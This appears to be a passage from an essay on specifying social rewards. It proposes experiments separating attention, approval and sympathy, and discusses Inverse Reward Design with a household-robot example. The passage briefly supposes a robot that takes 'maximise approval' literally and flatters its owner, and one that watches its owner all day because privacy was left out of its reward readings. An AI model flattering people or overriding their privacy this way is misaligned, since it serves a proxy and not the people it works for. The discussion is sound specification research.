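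These results support the comparison with hunger and suggest that a person's reward for company depends on how much of it they have had lately. But they don't identify which signal is rewarding, because ten hours alone deprives a person of eye contact, attention, approval, touch and chances to help all at once. A picture of friends laughing could remind them of any of these.

A human version of the barrier experiment would restore one of them at a time. Some participants could spend the ten hours with films of faces, some with a silent observer, and some with a stream of written praise from a person they never meet. Others could do work that helps a stranger who will never hear of them. If only the praise reduced the craving for company, approval would seem much more likely than attention to be the reward. The experimenters would need to check that the praise didn't just relieve boredom,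 perhaps by showing another group an equally interesting film about animals.

### Separating pairs of candidates in people

To separate attention from approval, an experimenter could give a child two buttons. One brings an adult who watches her closely for half a minute with a neutral expression. The other brings a note of praise from an adult who is busy elsewhere. The experimenter would then make the buttons harder to press and record when the child gives up on each. The child may press for attention only because attention has usually led to praise at home. If so, the first button's appeal should fade over many sessions without praise. A slow fade would be hard to distinguish from no fade, so the experiment would have to run for a long time.

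Approval from an unseen person is useful to study because it comes without a smile or a tone of voice. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes says he would be much happier to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than to hear that an obscure government official does, even if the official could do far more for him. If others feel the same, neither a simple reward for approving signals nor the admirer's usefulness explains the feeling.

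An experimenter could test this by asking people to submit a piece of writing to several judges. Each participant learns that one judge, who will never contact them, admired their piece. The experimenter varies how much participants like the judge and whether the judge could help their careers, then measures how much participants will pay to hear more. Praise also tells a writer that the work is good, which is pleasant in itself, so a comparison group could get an equally reliable verdict from a computer program. Participants who are rewarded for believing they are admired should lose the pleasure if a later message says that the judge had read someone else's piece.

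Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006) ran an experiment that separates concern for others from concern about their opinion. They gave people $10 to divide with a stranger, then offered them the option of leaving with $9, in which case the stranger would never hear about the game. Taking the $9 is worse than keeping the $10 for a selfish person and worse than sharing it for a generous one. Yet roughly a quarter of the participants in the first study took the $9. When the stranger would not find out about the division even if the participant stayed, hardly anyone left. Those who left seem to have cared more about what the stranger would think than about how the stranger fared.

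The opposite result, help that nobody learns of, would be good evidence against a reward for smiles or thanks, but weaker evidence against Byrnes's Approval Reward, because a person may take pride in what an imagined admirer would think. To separate pride from sympathy, an experimenter can let someone else help first. A sympathetic person should be about as pleased as if she had helped, while a person who wanted to be the helper should be disappointed. Daniel Batson and colleagues tried something like this in 1988 and found that people who felt strong empathy for a person in trouble were in a better mood after the trouble ended, whether or not they had ended it themselves.

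All of these tests measure what adults or children have come to value. To conclude that a reward is innate, researchers would have to test very young children, compare people with very different upbringings, or find the circuit, as Liu and colleagues did. It would be wrong to deprive a child of company for five days to get a clearer answer.

### Acting while the reward is uncertain

A programmer may have to build a system before these experiments are finished. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) proposes a way to do this, in which a robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted rather than as a complete definition of it.

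Let $\tilde R$ be the written reward and $R$ the true one. The method assumes that designers write rewards that work well in the environment they had in mind:

$$P(\tilde R \mid R) \propto e^{\beta V_R(\tilde R)}$$

Here $V_R(\tilde R)$ is the true reward the robot gets in that environment by following $\tilde R$, and $\beta$ reflects how careful the designer is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards are likely, and chooses plans that do tolerably well even under the less favourable of these.

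In the main example in "Inverse Reward Design", a designer writes a reward for a robot with grass, paths and a destination in mind, but the robot later meets lava. The reward gives lava no penalty because the designer never considered it, so a robot that simply maximizes the written reward walks across. A robot that uses the paper's method takes into account that the designer's original environment contained no lava. It therefore doesn't treat the missing penalty as evidence about whether lava is safe, and it goes around.

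Suppose that the designer of our household robot had only seen it choose between ignoring the owner, sitting nearby and playing, and wrote "maximise approval". Any of the other three rewards would have produced the same good behaviour, so the phrase gives no reason to prefer approval. The robot should leave the probability of each of the four readings at one quarter. If it then judges each of its seven acts by the worst score under any reading, it plays, which scores 3 whatever the designer meant. A robot that takes the phrase literally flatters the owner, which scores −1 if the designer meant wellbeing.

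This caution makes the robot less useful. Suppose the designer answers some questions, and her answers give the readings the same probabilities as our two tests did, with wellbeing at 0.76. The repair is then worth about $0.76 \times 5 = 3.8$ on average, compared with 3 for play, so a robot that maximises the average repairs the heating. The cautious robot still plays, because the repair is worth nothing under the other three readings, and the house stays cold. It would also avoid a harmless new carpet as much as it avoids lava.

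Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik (2020) let the designer choose how much to weigh the average against the bad cases. In a simple version, $\lambda$ is the weight on the average score and $1-\lambda$ is the weight on the worst. The repair scores about $3.8\lambda$ and play scores 3, so the robot repairs the heating when $\lambda$ is above roughly 0.79. No formula can choose $\lambda$, so the designer has to decide how much of the average score to give up for protection against a misunderstanding.

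Later work also tries to reduce the uncertainty. Sören Mindermann and colleagues (2018) have the robot ask its designer to choose between possible reward functions, picking the questions it expects to learn the most from. Ellis Ratner and colleagues (2018) have the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then infer a single reward function that fits them all. Both methods take up the designer's time, and a designer who has never thought about flattery may answer questions about it poorly.

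The method also needs the scores to share a common zero, such as the value of doing nothing. Otherwise, adding 10 to every eye contact score would stop that reading from ever being the worst case, even though it would not change what an eye contact robot does. And caution protects only against readings that the robot considers. If the owner would hate to be watched all day but no reading includes privacy, the robot may confidently choose to watch them all day because that scores well under every reading.

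### What an adequate specification must state

An adequate specification of a social reward has to answer at least seven questions. The mouse results answer some of them, and Byrnes's Sympathy Reward answers others:

| Question | Isolated FVB mice | Sympathy Reward |
|---|---|---|
| What is the input signal? | Gentle touch, perhaps with others | A learned prediction of what another person feels |
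| Whose state counts? | The mouse's own | Anyone the learner likes who triggers the person detector |
| Is the signal good or bad? | Contact is good, isolation is bad | A friend's pleasure is good, a friend's displeasure is bad |
| How does it depend on the learner's condition? | The need grows for about five days | It grows with arousal |
| When does the learner have enough? | After about an hour | Not stated |
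| How much does it weigh against other drives? | Unclear | Unknown, but neither very weak nor very strong |
| What happens when something fakes the signal? | A soft tunnel partly satisfies the mouse | A good actor gets sympathy |

It is easy to overlook whether a learner finds someone else's happiness good or bad. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* describes a crude form of envy in which the learner gets negative reward if it is unhappy and notices that someone else is happy. This circuit could use the same input as sympathy. A sympathetic learner and an envious one could therefore read other people's feelings equally well, but a neighbour's good luck would please the sympathetic learner and pain the envious one if it was unhappy.

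Even in mice, it is unclear how much the social drive should weigh against other drives, such as hunger. Liu and colleagues found that isolated mice lost weight and that part of the isolation circuit suppresses eating. Tomova and colleagues cite work in which isolated mice and rats ate more and gained fat. The length of isolation or the strain might explain the difference, but a programmer couldn't set the drive's weight from either result.

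Byrnes's *Notes* lists three ingredients for putting human-like social drives into an AI. First, the AI needs concepts of human emotions, with labels that the reward code can read. Second, it has to use those concepts when it notices or thinks about people, which Byrnes would encourage by rewarding it for paying attention to people. Third, those thoughts have to trigger something like Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

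The first two ingredients are ways of getting the input signal. They deal with the problem from Byrnes's example of Rita, which the seven questions leave out. The third ingredient covers most of the remaining questions at once. Byrnes would have the AI watch a lot of video to develop sympathy and talk to real people to develop a wish for approval. He doesn't say how much company would be enough for it or how the drives should be balanced.

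For approval, he does explain whose state counts, since video recognition could single out one person, as in the example of Hugh. But the software might also respond to a convincing fake video of that person, so the specification would have to state what reward the AI gets then.
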